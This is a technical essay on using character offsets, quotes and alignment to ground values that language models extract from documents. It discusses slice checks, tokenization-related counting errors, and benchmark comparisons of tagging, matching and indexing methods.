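# Character offsets as evidence for extracted fields, and how they fail

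## What does an offset pointer say about an extracted value?

Information extraction turns free text into records with fixed fields. An accounts department might extract the supplier, date and amount due from each invoice, and a hospital might extract drugs and doses from doctors' notes. Developers now often use a large language model for this, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes its answer one short piece at a time. They send the model the document and a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of each (a string of characters, a number, a list). The model returns a record in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values.

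A record of extracted values doesn't by itself link each value to a place in the document. A developer can add that link by requiring every value to come with the character positions where its supporting text starts and ends. A program can then compare the text at those positions with the value. This comparison is exact and takes little compute, but it is easy to infer too much from its result.

### Valid records with wrong values

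Some providers of language models enforce the schema while the model writes. *Structured outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its version of this feature, promises that no required field will be missing and that no value will fall outside a fixed list of options. This promise covers the form of the output, and OpenAI warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes". It also warns that if the input is unrelated to the schema, a model that always tries to fit the schema may hallucinate, or return values with no basis in the input. The schema rules add to this risk because every field must be required, and a developer who wants to allow an empty answer has to declare the type as a union such as "string or null". If an invoice schema asks for a due date as a plain string and the invoice gives none, the model can't return null. It has to write some string, and the schema would accept either "not stated"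 or a made-up date.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on whether their output fitted a schema and whether the values in it were correct. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 returned JSON that fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but on a weighted average it got the whole record right in about 49% of cases. The best model on single values, GLM-4.7, matched 83.0% of them. Some of the remaining 17% are differences in wording, because the scoring requires an exact match and "United States" is marked wrong where the reference answer is "American". Other errors are invented values. In one meeting transcript the target market was "15 to 35 years", and a model returned the well-formed and plausible "25 to 35". Enforcing the schema hardly helped. In a trial with three models on 115 transcripts, it changed the share of correct values by between −0.7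 and +3.3 percentage points.

Newer models have since overtaken these, but the same gap appears in other data. In one domain of *ExtractBench* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from PDF files, models produced valid output 90% of the time but passed only 12.5% of the time. In the dataset *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a "teacher" model's answers fit their schemas by construction, but about a third of the individual values still needed correction.

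Checking content therefore requires looking at the document. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes a pipeline that first validates the JSON against the schema. It then tests whether the extracted values appear in the page's OCR text, which requires no offsets, and finally tests whether the amounts add up.

### Offsets, spans and two checks

Take an invoice whose whole text is one short line, shown here above a ruler that counts its characters:

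```
Deposit: €500. Fee: €500.
0    5    10   15   20
```

This line is the source text, the exact string that is fixed before extraction and that all offsets refer to. An offset is a position in that string, counted from 0 in a stated unit. Here the unit is the character, so a space, a full stop and the euro sign each count as one. The text has 25 characters, with the "D" at offset 0 and the first "5" at offset 10.

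A span runs from a start offset up to, but not including, an end offset. It is usually written [start, end), with a square bracket for the included offset and a round bracket for the excluded one. The deposit's "500" occupies positions 10, 11 and 12, so its span is [10,13). The fee's "500" is [21,24). Excluding the end position simplifies the arithmetic. A span's length is its end minus its start, and two neighbouring spans such as [0,14) and [14,25) meet without sharing a character.

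A record with offsets for this invoice looks like this:

```json
{
  "deposit": {"value": "500", "start": 10, "end": 13},
  "fee":     {"value": "500", "start": 21, "end": 24}
}
```

Two checks can run on it. A substring search ignores the offsets and tests whether a value occurs anywhere in the source text. "500" does, so both fields pass. A slice check tests whether the text between the given offsets equals the given value. The slices [10,13) and [21,24) are both "500", so both fields pass again. An invented fee of "450" would fail both checks. If the model had given the fee's span as [20,23), the slice would be "€50", so the fee would fail the slice check but still pass the substring search.

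Many systems also ask for a quote, which is text that the model gives as copied from the source text. For the fee, the quote might be "Fee: €500", at [15,24). The span that is supposed to support a value is its evidence span, and as this example shows, it may differ in wording from the value itself. The slice check then compares the slice with the quote. The longer span is the better evidence here, because it takes in the label that makes the number a fee. (The offsets themselves may come from the model, or from a program that looks up the quote afterwards.)

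### Location, support and origin

If we swap the two pointers, so that the deposit gets [21,24) and the fee gets [10,13), each slice is still "500" and the record passes the slice check. Both values are also correct, but anyone who follows the fee's pointer finds the deposit.

The example shows that people can take a pointer to mean at least three things: location (this text appears here), support (this text supports this value for this field), and origin (the model took the value from here). A slice check tests only location, and does so conclusively because two strings are either equal or not. In the swapped record, the location claims are true but the support claims are false.

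To test whether a source supports a value, a person or program has to interpret the text, for example by recognizing that "Fee:" applies to the number after it. In *BatteryLake*, Zhu, Wang and Wen (2026) describe a system that collects facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers. They define a grounded value as one that comes with a verbatim quotation, which must occur in the named source and entail the value. Their automatic check rejects a value only if its quotation is absent from the source, so an invented value passes if the model quotes a real but irrelevant sentence. Entailment is left to the model's instructions and to human reviewers, who see the value and its evidence side by side. Zhu and colleagues write that the check turns most hallucinations into detectable failures, but they haven't shown this, because they give no measured error rate for the extraction.

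The hallucination rate in *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on product information, has the same gap, as the paper acknowledges. The rate counts an answer as a violation if it cites a source that was not in the input, gives a value where the reference calls for abstention, or gives a wrong value where a reference value exists. A citation of a source that was available but irrelevant may not be counted.

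A claim about origin is a claim about what happened inside the model. Suppose the model read the deposit, assumed that the fee would be the same, wrote "500" and then attached [21,24). The pointer would be correct about location and support but wrong about origin. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) draws a similar distinction. A corroborative attribution compares the content of an output with the content of a source, whereas a contributive attribution concerns the source's influence on the model. The paper limits contributive attribution to training data, whereas the passage here is in the model's input. Its point that a corroborative attribution would still hold if a different model had produced the same output applies here too, so comparing a record with its document cannot show where the value came from. Someone has to change the passage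 and see whether the answer changes, or look inside the model.

### Copied, normalised, inferred and missing values

The deposit and the fee are copied character for character from the text, so the slice check can compare the slice directly with the value. Many other fields are not copied verbatim, so this comparison does not work for them.

A normalised value states the same fact in a standard form. For example, an invoice may contain "15 March 2024" where the schema requires 2024-03-15. The string "2024-03-15" occurs nowhere in the document, so both checks reject a correct extraction if they compare against the value. The usual fix is to store the quote "15 March 2024" beside the value. The slice check then runs on the quote, and a date parser converts the quote so that the result can be compared with the value. The pointer then shows only which text was converted, not whether the conversion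 is right. "03/04/2024" can sit at exactly the stated offsets and still mean either 3 April or 4 March. In the file format of brat, a tool for annotating text by hand, one line records the span and its text, and a separate line links that span to an entry in an outside resource, such as the Wikipedia article on Barack Obama.

An inferred value may have no source text to convert. If the schema for the small invoice had a field for the total, the right answer would be 1000, which does not appear in the line. The evidence would be the two amounts and their addition. A single start and end can cover both amounts only as one long span, [10,24), which also includes everything between them. The brat format allows several spans per annotation, so it can mark "North America" in "North and South America" as 0 to 5 plus 16 to 23. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one paragraph calls Hal Ashby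 an American film director, another calls Ciro Ippolito Italian, and the schema has a true-or-false field for whether they share a nationality. The answer is "false", a word that neither statement contains. A pointer can show the premises of such a value, but the inference from them needs a separate check.

Some inferences don't even have premises in the document, because the model fills the gap with what it learned in training. Goel and Kiraly (2025), in *Introducing LangExtract*, which describes Google's open-source extraction library, distinguish information derived from the source text from information inferred from the model's world knowledge, and note that the accuracy of the latter depends heavily on the model and the prompt. A pointer attached to a value inferred from world knowledge is not evidence for it. Zhu and colleagues forbid such values, so their system may not guess a battery's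 chemistry from the name of a dataset, but this rule reduces coverage. *RACE* (2017), which presents reading-comprehension questions from Chinese school examinations, makes a similar objection to datasets in which every answer must be a span of the passage, calling that restriction possibly "unrealistic".

A null value means "the document does not state this". Only the whole text, [0,25) in the running example, can support an absence. A null should therefore carry no offsets, which leaves a slice check with nothing to test. But invention begins when a model fills a field that should be null. Zhu and colleagues reserve the word "hallucination" for this case, where the reference answer is "not stated". In an example from Google's *Structured outputs*, the schema for a recipe has an optional preparation time, the recipe gives only a baking time of 9 to 11 minutes, and the sample answer leaves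 the field out. If the model had written 11, it could have pointed to the "11" in the text and passed the slice check.

### Annotations kept apart from the text

Storing positions separately from a text is much older than language models. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, need to record which words are nouns or where sentences end. They can write tags into the text itself or keep them in a separate file. Thompson and McKelvie (1997), in *Hyperlink semantics for standoff markup of read-only documents*, called the second method "standoff annotation" and gave three reasons for it. The text may be read-only or too large to copy, the annotations may overlap in ways that a single set of nested tags cannot represent, and the text may have restricted distribution while the annotations can be shared freely. Their links pointed to numbered words rather than characters.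 The TIPSTER architecture for text-processing systems used numeric start and end positions but counted them in bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. GATE, a toolkit that took its annotation model from TIPSTER, gives each annotation a start and an end offset and describes the model as roughly equivalent to standoff markup.

brat's format follows the convention used above. The text file never changes, offsets count from 0, and the end is exclusive, so "Japan" at the start of a document is 0 to 5. Each annotation also repeats the text it covers. brat's *Annotation Data Format* makes this copy mandatory, partly to allow more sanity checking, whereas an earlier format from the BioNLP'09 shared task did not. Comparing the copy with the text at the offsets is a slice check. In *Adding automatically generated annotations*, a thread on the brat mailing list, Ghufran (2016) reported that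 brat had rejected annotation files he generated with his own program, and asked whether he could bypass the comparison. Goran Topic replied that it could not be turned off and that it existed to catch errors like his, where the first annotation was off by 36 bytes.

Question answering uses the same device for a different purpose. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the shortest segment that answered each one, which produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. They chose spans partly because such answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. The data stores each answer's text and start position, as Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* shows, so the end must be computed. Wolfram Data Repository's *SQuAD v1.1* computes it for an example as start plus length minus one, because its ranges include the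 last character, and then checks that the slice equals the answer. A later version of the dataset added more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text, according to *A Survey on Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (2019). These questions are similar to extraction cases where a field should be null but a plausible number appears nearby.

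When a crowdworker highlights a phrase to answer a question, that one action records where the phrase is (location), that the worker judged it to answer the question (support), and that the answer came from it (origin). A language model that fills a record does not establish all three in one action. In LangExtract, the sample extractions that a developer writes to guide the model contain only text and attributes, and the library maps each extracted item back to character offsets in the source.

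## Can a language model state correct offsets itself?

A developer could have the model write the start and end offsets into the record, instead of mapping the extracted text back to offsets as LangExtract does. But in published tests, models that answer without first reasoning at length often get these numbers wrong, even for a single sentence. They do much better when the text includes the positions for them to copy. Extended reasoning can also help on short texts, and a model that can run code can compute the offsets instead of counting characters itself.

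### Why counting characters is hard

A language model doesn't receive its input as characters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are strings such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers differ, but one plausible division of the invoice line looks like this (␣ stands for a space):

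```
token    Deposit   :   ␣€   500   .    ␣Fee   :    ␣€   500   .
length   7         1   2    3     1    4      1    2    3     1
start    0         7   8    10    13   14     18   19   21    24
```

The model receives only the first row, as ten vocabulary numbers. To state where the fee's "500" starts, it needs the length of each of the eight tokens before it and must add them up: 7 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 21. If it answers without writing intermediate steps, it must have this total ready when it writes the first digit.

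Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, explain that models learn only indirectly how many characters a token contains. The positional information models get mainly helps them relate tokens to one another and gives them no ready index. It also tracks tokens, not characters. For example, the fee's "500" is the ninth token but starts at character 21. Semin and colleagues therefore call offsets that a model states directly "informed guesses".

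If a model miscounts the characters in one token, every offset after it shifts. Suppose it counts " €" as one character instead of two. The offsets for the deposit's amount are then one too low, and those for the fee's amount, which has two such tokens before it, are two too low, at [19,22). The slice there is " €5". Such errors can add up over a long document.

Exact offsets are still possible in principle. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves a simple result about a related task, counting how often a given letter occurs in a text. The count for the whole text is the sum of the counts for its tokens. Since the vocabulary is finite, a table with one entry per token would hold all the information needed. The same reasoning applies to lengths:

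```
start of token k  =  length of token 1 + length of token 2 + … + length of token k−1
```

So tokenization doesn't rule out a correct offset, but the model would have to learn the length of each token and add many of these lengths without error. How well a given model does this has to be tested.

*SyntaxBench* (2026) includes a stress test that reverses the task: the model gets a document and two character offsets and has to return the text between them. Each of the 400 documents has 200 to 500 words, but excerpts from English Wikipedia average 2,128 characters and documents built from a random vocabulary average 3,593. A model that estimated positions from the number of words and the usual length of an English word would probably return the wrong text for the random-vocabulary documents.

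### Three ways to point at a passage

A model can also refer to a passage without giving numbers. Semin and colleagues sort earlier methods into three families. In tagging, the model usually copies the whole text and puts markers around the passage. In indexing, it writes the start and end positions. In matching, it repeats only the passage, and a program then looks for it in the source text. The table shows what each method would produce for the fee and how long that output would be.

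| Method | Output for the fee | Output length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `Deposit: €500. Fee: €<entity type="FEE">500</entity>.` | n + 28m |
| Indexing | `[21:24] = FEE` | 17m |
| Matching | `[{"text": "500", "label": "FEE"}]` | 13 + m(29 + l) |

Here n is the length of the source text, m the number of spans and l their average length. Semin and colleagues estimated the constants from their own output formats, with three-letter labels. For a contract of 10,000 characters with five spans of 12 characters each, tagging would take 10,140 characters of output, matching 218 and indexing 85. Tagging takes far more than the other two because it copies the contract, while indexing takes only 133 characters fewer than matching.

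Tagging and matching can also fail, because models don't always copy text exactly. They may correct a typo or change a capital letter, so the program that searches for the copied text has to allow for such differences.

### Early attempts at indexing

In a 2024 study of propaganda, Hasanain, Ahmad and Alam asked a language model for the start and end character positions of each propagandistic passage. According to a summary by Semin and colleagues, the positions were inaccurate. Hasanain and colleagues attributed this to the model's lack of explicit access to character indices, and located the passages by string matching instead.

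Akomeah, Kruschwitz and colleagues (2025), in *Quabynar at GermEval 2025 Candy Speech Detection*, took the same route. They had entered a competition to find "candy speech", meaning encouraging or appreciative remarks, in German YouTube comments. For their first submission they asked the model Mistral NeMo for a label and the start and end offsets of each remark. It scored zero on every measure. For the second they asked the same model for the label and the exact phrase, and a short program searched the comment for that phrase. This raised the F1 score for labels to 0.38. (F1 combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, and runs from 0 to 1.)

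The first submission also scored zero for labels, and that score ignores positions. Its answers contained broken JSON, labels that weren't on the list and offsets that weren't whole numbers, so much of its failure had nothing to do with counting. The second submission used the search and still scored only 0.02 for spans. A third, with another Mistral model and the same search, reached 0.26. A program can find the exact position of a phrase, but the span is still wrong if the model chose the wrong phrase.

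### The same models with different methods

Semin and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they ran all three methods with the same models on the same texts. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and four models with downloadable weights: Qwen3-8B, Mistral Small 24B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B (the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters). They turned off reasoning by default and averaged the results for the four downloadable models over five runs.

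Three of their tasks use ordinary text. The first is to find the names of people, organizations and places in 7,523 examples from thirteen languages. The second is to find the grammatical errors in 504 English texts by learners, and to label each as a missing, unnecessary or wrong piece of text. The third is to find errors in 867 machine translations from English into nine languages and to grade each as minor or major. (A fourth, artificial task tests repeated strings.)

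The prompt stated the same indexing conventions as in the invoice example, so a wrong offset was not just a misunderstanding about where to start counting.

The score is an F1 based on overlapping characters. Let P be the set of character positions in the model's spans and G the set of positions in the gold spans, the ones that annotators marked as correct. Then

```
precision = |P ∩ G| / |P|
recall    = |P ∩ G| / |G|
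F1        = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

In the stricter version, which the figures below use, a shared position counts only if the labels match too. The fee pointer that failed the slice check earlier, [20,23) instead of [21,24), shares positions 21 and 22 with the correct span, so its precision, recall and F1 are all two thirds. An F1 of 28% therefore doesn't mean that 28% of the spans were exactly right, and the true share may well be lower. F1 also falls when a model misses or mislabels a name, so only the differences between methods are evidence about offsets.

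The table gives F1 in percent. For the results in the last column, Semin and colleagues wrote the character position in front of every word of the input.

| Task and model | Tagging | Matching | Indexing | Indexing with positions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, Qwen3-8B | 73.3 | 74.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 |
| Names, Llama 3.3 70B | 82.8 | 81.7 | 27.7 | 70.0 |
| Names, GPT-5-mini | 74.3 | 79.0 | 38.3 | 78.9 |
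| Grammar errors, Qwen3-8B | 27.2 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 11.0 |
| Grammar errors, GPT-5-mini | 37.4 | 22.4 | 7.7 | 27.1 |
| Translation errors, Qwen3-8B | 10.2 | 11.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Translation errors, GPT-5-mini | 12.2 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 11.3 |

On names, Llama scores about 82 when it tags or repeats the names, so it can recognise most of them. It scores 28 when it has to give their positions. The inputs average only 112 characters and about two names, and a one-page invoice is many times longer.

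The grammar texts average 867 characters and the errors in them only about four, so an offset that is five characters out can miss its target completely. Indexing scores 10.4 at best on this task. Matching also does poorly here, partly because these texts have extra spaces around punctuation, which models tend to leave out when they repeat a passage. (LogitMatch, a method by Semin and colleagues that forces the model to copy exactly, reduces this problem.)

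Every method scores low on translation errors, and the gaps between methods are small. Models and annotators often disagree about what counts as an error and how serious it is, and this affects the scores far more than the offsets do. When the severity grades don't have to match, GPT-5-mini scores 19.0 with indexing and between 24.9 and 27.5 with the other three methods.

In a typical miss from this last task, Gemma gave the span of an error in a Czech sentence as [247,261), which starts in the middle of the word "letadla" and stops after the first letter of "letět". With positions in the text, it gave [253,266), which covers the phrase "budete letět," exactly. The first span started six characters early and ended five characters early. A person looking at that part of the sentence would probably guess the intended phrase, and the overlap score would give partial credit, but a slice check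 against the phrase would fail.

Small slips of this kind seem to be rare when a program works out the positions. In *Semantic Span Annotation*, Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tagging alone. A program then matched the tagged passages against the original document to recover their offsets. Scores for exact offsets and scores that allowed some tolerance differed by under 3 percentage points on average. Goyal and colleagues conclude that models place boundaries precisely and mainly fail by missing spans altogether.

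That conclusion is too generous, because for gold spans under 100 characters the tolerance is only one character at each end. The small difference between the two scores shows that one-character slips are rare, but larger boundary errors count as wrong under both. In one of their examples, a model had to tag the sample sizes in a medical abstract. It tagged a passage beginning "7 with autism, 8 with", where annotators had marked only the two numbers. The program correctly recovers the offsets of that passage, but they cover too much text.

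### Copying positions instead of counting

Writing positions into the text turns most of the counting into copying. In the format that Semin and colleagues used, the invoice would become:

```
0::Deposit: 9::€500. 15::Fee: 20::€500.
```

The inserted numbers give character positions in the original text. To locate the "500" in the fee, the model can copy 20, add one for the euro sign to get the start offset, and add three more to get the end offset. It still has to do some arithmetic, but only within one word.

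On names, this raised Llama's score from 27.7 to 70.0 and brought GPT-5-mini level with matching. On grammar errors, Gemma's score rose from 9.4 to 48.3, close to its 52.9 for tagging. Qwen3-8B gained much less. Semin and colleagues suggest that the inserted numbers interfere with a model's understanding of the text, which would fit the smaller models' weak results. The numbers also lengthen the input, which reduces the saving that makes indexing attractive.

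Models also make errors when they copy numbers from the input. *TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested this on a transcript of US Congress proceedings with about 2,800 sentences and 120,000 tokens. The transcript gives each sentence's start and end times in milliseconds. The model gets a quote of one to ten sentences and has to find it in the transcript, then copy the times at which it starts and ends. McCammon tested six models from Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 families.

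Besides correct answers and complete misses, McCammon found a distinct group of errors in which the start or end time was off by exactly one sentence. How often this happened depended on the layout. The speech-to-text service delivers the transcript as JSON, with the start and end times before each sentence. When he used this format and put the quote after the transcript, 12 to 16% of answers were off by one. When he put each sentence before its times, and the quote before the transcript, the rate fell to about 5%. The JSON layout may cause these errors because the numbers directly after a sentence belong to the next one. The errors are hard to notice because the times do appear in the transcript.

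With the JSON layout, putting the quote before the transcript improved accuracy by about 14 to 16 percentage points for quotes of two to five sentences and by about 3 points for single sentences. Even in the better layout, accuracy in the main experiment was 88.1% for quotes from the first third of the transcript and 79.2% for quotes from the last third. This gap was much smaller across ten other transcripts, so it may depend on the document.

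Reasoning partly made up for a bad layout. In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the worst arrangement gave about 37% exact answers without reasoning and 72 to 77% with it. The best arrangement rose from about 89% to about 95 or 96%. The model typically used 600 to 850 tokens of reasoning, far fewer than it would need to count through a transcript of that length.

Still, McCammon advises against using a language model to locate a verbatim quote. An ordinary search is cheaper and faster, and he ran the exact-match tests only to measure the effects of format and placement. A model is useful when the wording differs, for example when the quote has "U.S." and the transcript has "United States". Even then, he gets the best results when a conventional approximate-matching program first picks out a short stretch of the transcript and the model searches only that stretch. This raised accuracy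 by 4 to 50 percentage points compared with having the model search the whole transcript, and cut the average cost of a correct answer from 5.5 cents to less than half a cent.

Developers can apply the same idea to extraction by giving passages short names. In *Unlocking Criminal Court Decisions*, Knap, Kvapilíková and colleagues (2026) extract facts about traffic offences from Slovak judgments. Their model first copies the text that supports each fact. The pipeline then aligns the copy with the judgment and wraps the passage in a tag with an identifier, such as "s1" or "s2". Later steps refer to the identifier, so the model never has to write a character position.

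Knap and colleagues avoid offsets written by the model because these are sensitive to differences in whitespace, punctuation and indexing. They cite the GermEval entry by Akomeah and colleagues, with its broken JSON, for this, and don't test stated offsets themselves. They also cite *Lost in Formatting*, a 2026 paper by Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro, for the point that the best way to represent evidence varies between models and datasets. Their design is a sensible precaution, but it provides little evidence of how well the newer model they use, GPT-5.6 Terra, would count characters.

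### Counting at length, or running a search

A model that reasons before it answers can list the characters of a sentence with their numbers and read the offset off the list, instead of having to produce it in one go. Semin and colleagues saw Qwen3-8B do this when they turned its reasoning on. On names, its score for plain indexing rose from 19.1 to 69.8, still well below the 84.3 it reached by tagging with reasoning on.

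Reasoning didn't help indexing on the longer grammar texts, where the score fell from 10.4 to 6.7, or on translation errors, where it barely moved, from 7.5 to 7.6. Semin and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model sometimes listed so many characters that it reached the limit of 16,384 tokens before answering. The method scales badly because the list grows with the document. If each character takes at least two tokens, one for itself and one for its number, a contract of 10,000 characters needs at least 20,000 tokens, which is more than the model would use to copy the whole contract with tags.

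A strict output format can also keep a model from counting before it answers. In the same tests, models with no enforced format sometimes reasoned briefly before answering, and enforcing a JSON schema from the start prevented this. Models with a separate reasoning phase don't have this problem, because the schema applies only to the final answer.

If the model can run code, it can hand the counting over. For the fee in the invoice, two lines of Python are enough:

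```python
start = source.find("Fee: €500")      # 15
end = start + len("Fee: €500")        # 24
```

Because the offsets now come from a computation on the text, they are as exact on the last page of a contract as in the first line. If the quoted string isn't in the text, `find` returns −1, and the model can reread the passage and correct its quote. A model that guesses offsets gets no such signal when it is wrong.

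Using code to find offsets works only if the code reads the stored source text. If the model types the document into its code as a string, the search runs on the model's copy, and a single dropped space shifts every offset after it. The model also has to choose the right string to search for. A search for "500" alone returns 10, the offset of the deposit amount.

The comparisons by Semin, McCammon and Akomeah and their colleagues didn't let models call a search function, so they don't show how reliably models would use one. The search function's arithmetic doesn't need testing, but a model could skip the search and write a plausible number, or miscopy the result into the record. The models in these comparisons are also older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may count better without help. A developer can avoid relying on the model to search or count by having it return only the quote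 and running the same search in their own program every time.

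## How are offsets computed from quoted text?

A plain search for a quote succeeds only if the model copied the text exactly. Most of the work in real systems goes into handling quotes with small copying errors. A program can reject such a quote or look for the most similar passage in the source text. Some systems instead restrict what the model can write so that it can't make these errors.

Copying errors are common enough that developers have to plan for them. In *SafePassage*, Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025) had nine models extract dates, judges, places and other details from Canadian refugee decisions, each with a short copied passage as evidence. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, altered about 5% of these passages, and the worst, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, altered 42%. Many of the changes fixed errors in the documents, such as stray spaces left by scanning. A model would quote "o ctober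 2007" as "October 2007", for example. Models also corrected spelling and capitals, added or dropped words, and in one case changed "(in chamb ers)" to the French "(in chambres)".

Newer models still sometimes fail such checks. *FIRME* (2026) describes a system that extracts relations from investor documents and checks the quote behind each one. On investor calls, 3.3% of the relations from Claude Opus 4.6 and 6.6% of those from GPT-5.4-mini failed. These rates also include relations whose named entity the check couldn't trace, so the rate of miscopied quotes alone may be lower.

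A strict search would reject every altered quote, including "October 2007", where the date is right.

### LangExtract's exact, partial and approximate matches

LangExtract, the Google library mentioned earlier, tries several kinds of match in turn. LangExtract's *Alignment and Spans*, the guide to a port of the library to the programming language Elixir, describes the rules as of version 1.6.0 of Google's code, which the port follows. According to LangExtract's *Changelog* (2026), the port's developers use differential tests, which compare two implementations, to keep its behaviour from changing. Google's own release notes agree with the guide on two points. They record the switch to the approximate method described below (NewReleases' *github google/langextract v1.3.0*) and state that an extraction without a match has no character interval (NewReleases' *github google/langextract v1.2.0*).

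The program first cuts both the quote and the source text into tokens. These are words, not the pieces that a language model reads. It then goes through these stages:

1. **Exact match.** The program looks for the quote's tokens as an unbroken run in the source text, ignoring capital letters. If it finds one, it returns that span with the status `exact`. (A first pass places all the exact matches of a batch together, which matters when strings repeat.)
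2. **Match of the opening words.** Otherwise it looks for the longest run that starts with the quote's first token. It returns only that run, with the status `lesser`.
3. **Approximate match.** Otherwise it computes a longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. At this stage it also trims word endings, so that "fees" matches "fee". If the result passes two thresholds, the status is `fuzzy`.
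4. **No match.** Otherwise the status is `not_found` and there are no offsets.

The thresholds in the third stage are

```
coverage = matched tokens / tokens in the quote            ≥ 0.75
density  = matched tokens / tokens in the matched window   ≥ 1/3
```

Coverage limits how much of the quote can be missing from the source text. Density limits how widely the matched words can be scattered. Here is what the stages would do with four possible quotes for the fee in the invoice, `Deposit: €500. Fee: €500.`

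| Quote from the model | Status | Span returned |
|---|---|---|
| `fee: €500` | `exact` | [15,24), "Fee: €500" |
| `Fee: €500 per month` | `lesser` | [15,24), "Fee: €500" |
| `Fees: €500` | `fuzzy` | [15,24), "Fee: €500" |
| `Service charge: €80` | `not_found` | none |

Even a status of `exact` doesn't mean the two strings are equal. The first quote has a lowercase "f", so it would fail a slice check. In the second row, the words "per month" are invented, and the only sign of this is the status `lesser`.

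Now take a worse quote, "Deposits: €500. Fee: €450.", in which the model has added an "s" and made up the second amount. If only words and numbers count as tokens, this quote has four: deposits, 500, fee and 450. The first stage fails because "deposits" isn't in the invoice. The second fails for the same reason, since its run has to start with the quote's first token. The third stage trims "deposits" to "deposit" and finds three tokens in the right order: deposit, 500, fee. Coverage is 3/4, which just meets the threshold of 0.75. The three tokens are next to each other in the invoice, so density is 3/3. LangExtract would therefore return [0,18), "Deposit: €500. Fee", with the status `fuzzy`. (If punctuation marks also count as tokens, 9 of 10 match and the quote passes more easily.)

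A record that gives the fee as 450 based on this quote now points to real text that doesn't contain 450. The matching rules give every token the same weight, so a wrong amount counts the same as a wrong "the". The rules also allow more errors in longer quotes. In a 20-token quote, five tokens can fail to match, and the other 15 can be spread over 45 tokens of the source text.

Coverage also doesn't account for words that the model left out. Suppose a medical note reads "Patient is not allergic to penicillin" and the model quotes it as "Patient is allergic to penicillin". With the default settings, the second stage accepts the first two words and returns "Patient is" as a `lesser` match. If the developer has turned that stage off, the approximate match finds all five of the quote's tokens in a window of six, so coverage is 5/5 and density is 5/6. The span is then the whole original sentence,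 so a person who reads it will see the "not", but a program that only checks whether a span exists won't detect the error.

This search can't produce offsets outside the document or in the middle of a word, because the program takes every boundary from a token in the source text. A quote with no match in the document gets no offsets. Wrong values can still get through, and the guide advises developers who need verbatim text to compare the span with the source text again. For amounts and dates, I would also require the value or its original wording to occur inside the returned span, which would reject the 450 above.

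The search covers only the extracted text, not the attributes the model can attach to an extraction, such as a date in standard form. LangExtract labels these attributes "untrusted" because nothing ties them to the source text. Developers can tighten the matching by raising the coverage threshold or turning off the `lesser` stage, but more correct extractions will then lack offsets. The port and Google's original code can also produce different partial matches, a difference documented in LangExtract. After the first pass, the port handles each remaining quote separately, whereas Google's code compares the source text with all the quotes in the batch joined together.

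### SafePassage: a similar passage, then a test of support

Barrow and colleagues add a step after the search. They call a passage safe if it exists in the document and supports the extracted value, and their pipeline has a separate part for each condition.

The first part is the extractor, an ordinary language model that fills a schema. For each item, it returns a value, which may be in a standard form, and a "context" copied from the document. It is prompted to copy only the item and one or two neighbouring words as context.

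The second part is the aligner, which looks for the context in the document. Barrow and colleagues' abstract calls it global, but it uses the Smith–Waterman algorithm, a method of local alignment that biologists developed to find similar stretches in two molecular sequences. It works on characters here. It lines up part of the context with part of the document, allows gaps and mismatches, and keeps the pairing with the best score. If that pairing is L characters long and M of them match, then

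```
alignment score = M / L      (keep the extraction if this is at least 0.6)
```

In one example, 31 of 35 characters match, a ratio of 0.886. The low threshold allows contexts with repaired scanning errors and dropped words, but it also allows wrong numbers. For the invoice, the alignment between the quote "Fee: €450" and the source text matches "Fee: €", skips the 4, and then matches "50", so 8 of 9 characters match, a ratio of 0.89.

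Another weakness of the formula is that L is the length of the aligned stretch, not the whole quote. With ordinary penalties for gaps and mismatches, a local alignment ends where the quote stops resembling the source. A quote such as "Fee: €500, refundable on request" could therefore score 1.0 if only its first nine characters match and the rest is invented.

The third part is the scorer, which tests whether the aligned passage supports the value. One version uses natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The program turns the extracted item into a short statement, such as "Hearing Date: 2012-01-17", and a small model estimates the probability that the statement follows from the passage, in this case "date(s) of hearing january 17, 2012". Another version asks GPT-4.1 to reason about the pair and give a verdict.

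The scorer is necessary because a correctly copied passage can be useless as evidence. In the refugee decisions, one model gave "Canada" as a place and quoted "refugee protection division". Another item listed a hearing as private, with only "date(s) of hearing" as its quote. Both quotes were in the document, so searching the text could not have rejected them. A scorer could also catch the swapped pointers in the invoice if the evidence for the fee read "Deposit: €500".

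To test the scorers, Barrow and colleagues had people label 1,500 extractions and used up to 500 of these for training. In the table, precision is the share of flagged items that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the scorer flagged.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3, a small inference model, without further training | 0.319 | 0.210 |
| HHEM 2.1, a ready-made hallucination detector | 0.800 | 0.235 |
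| GPT-4.1 as grader | 0.878 | 0.782 |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts and then on 500 human labels | 0.928 | 0.857 |

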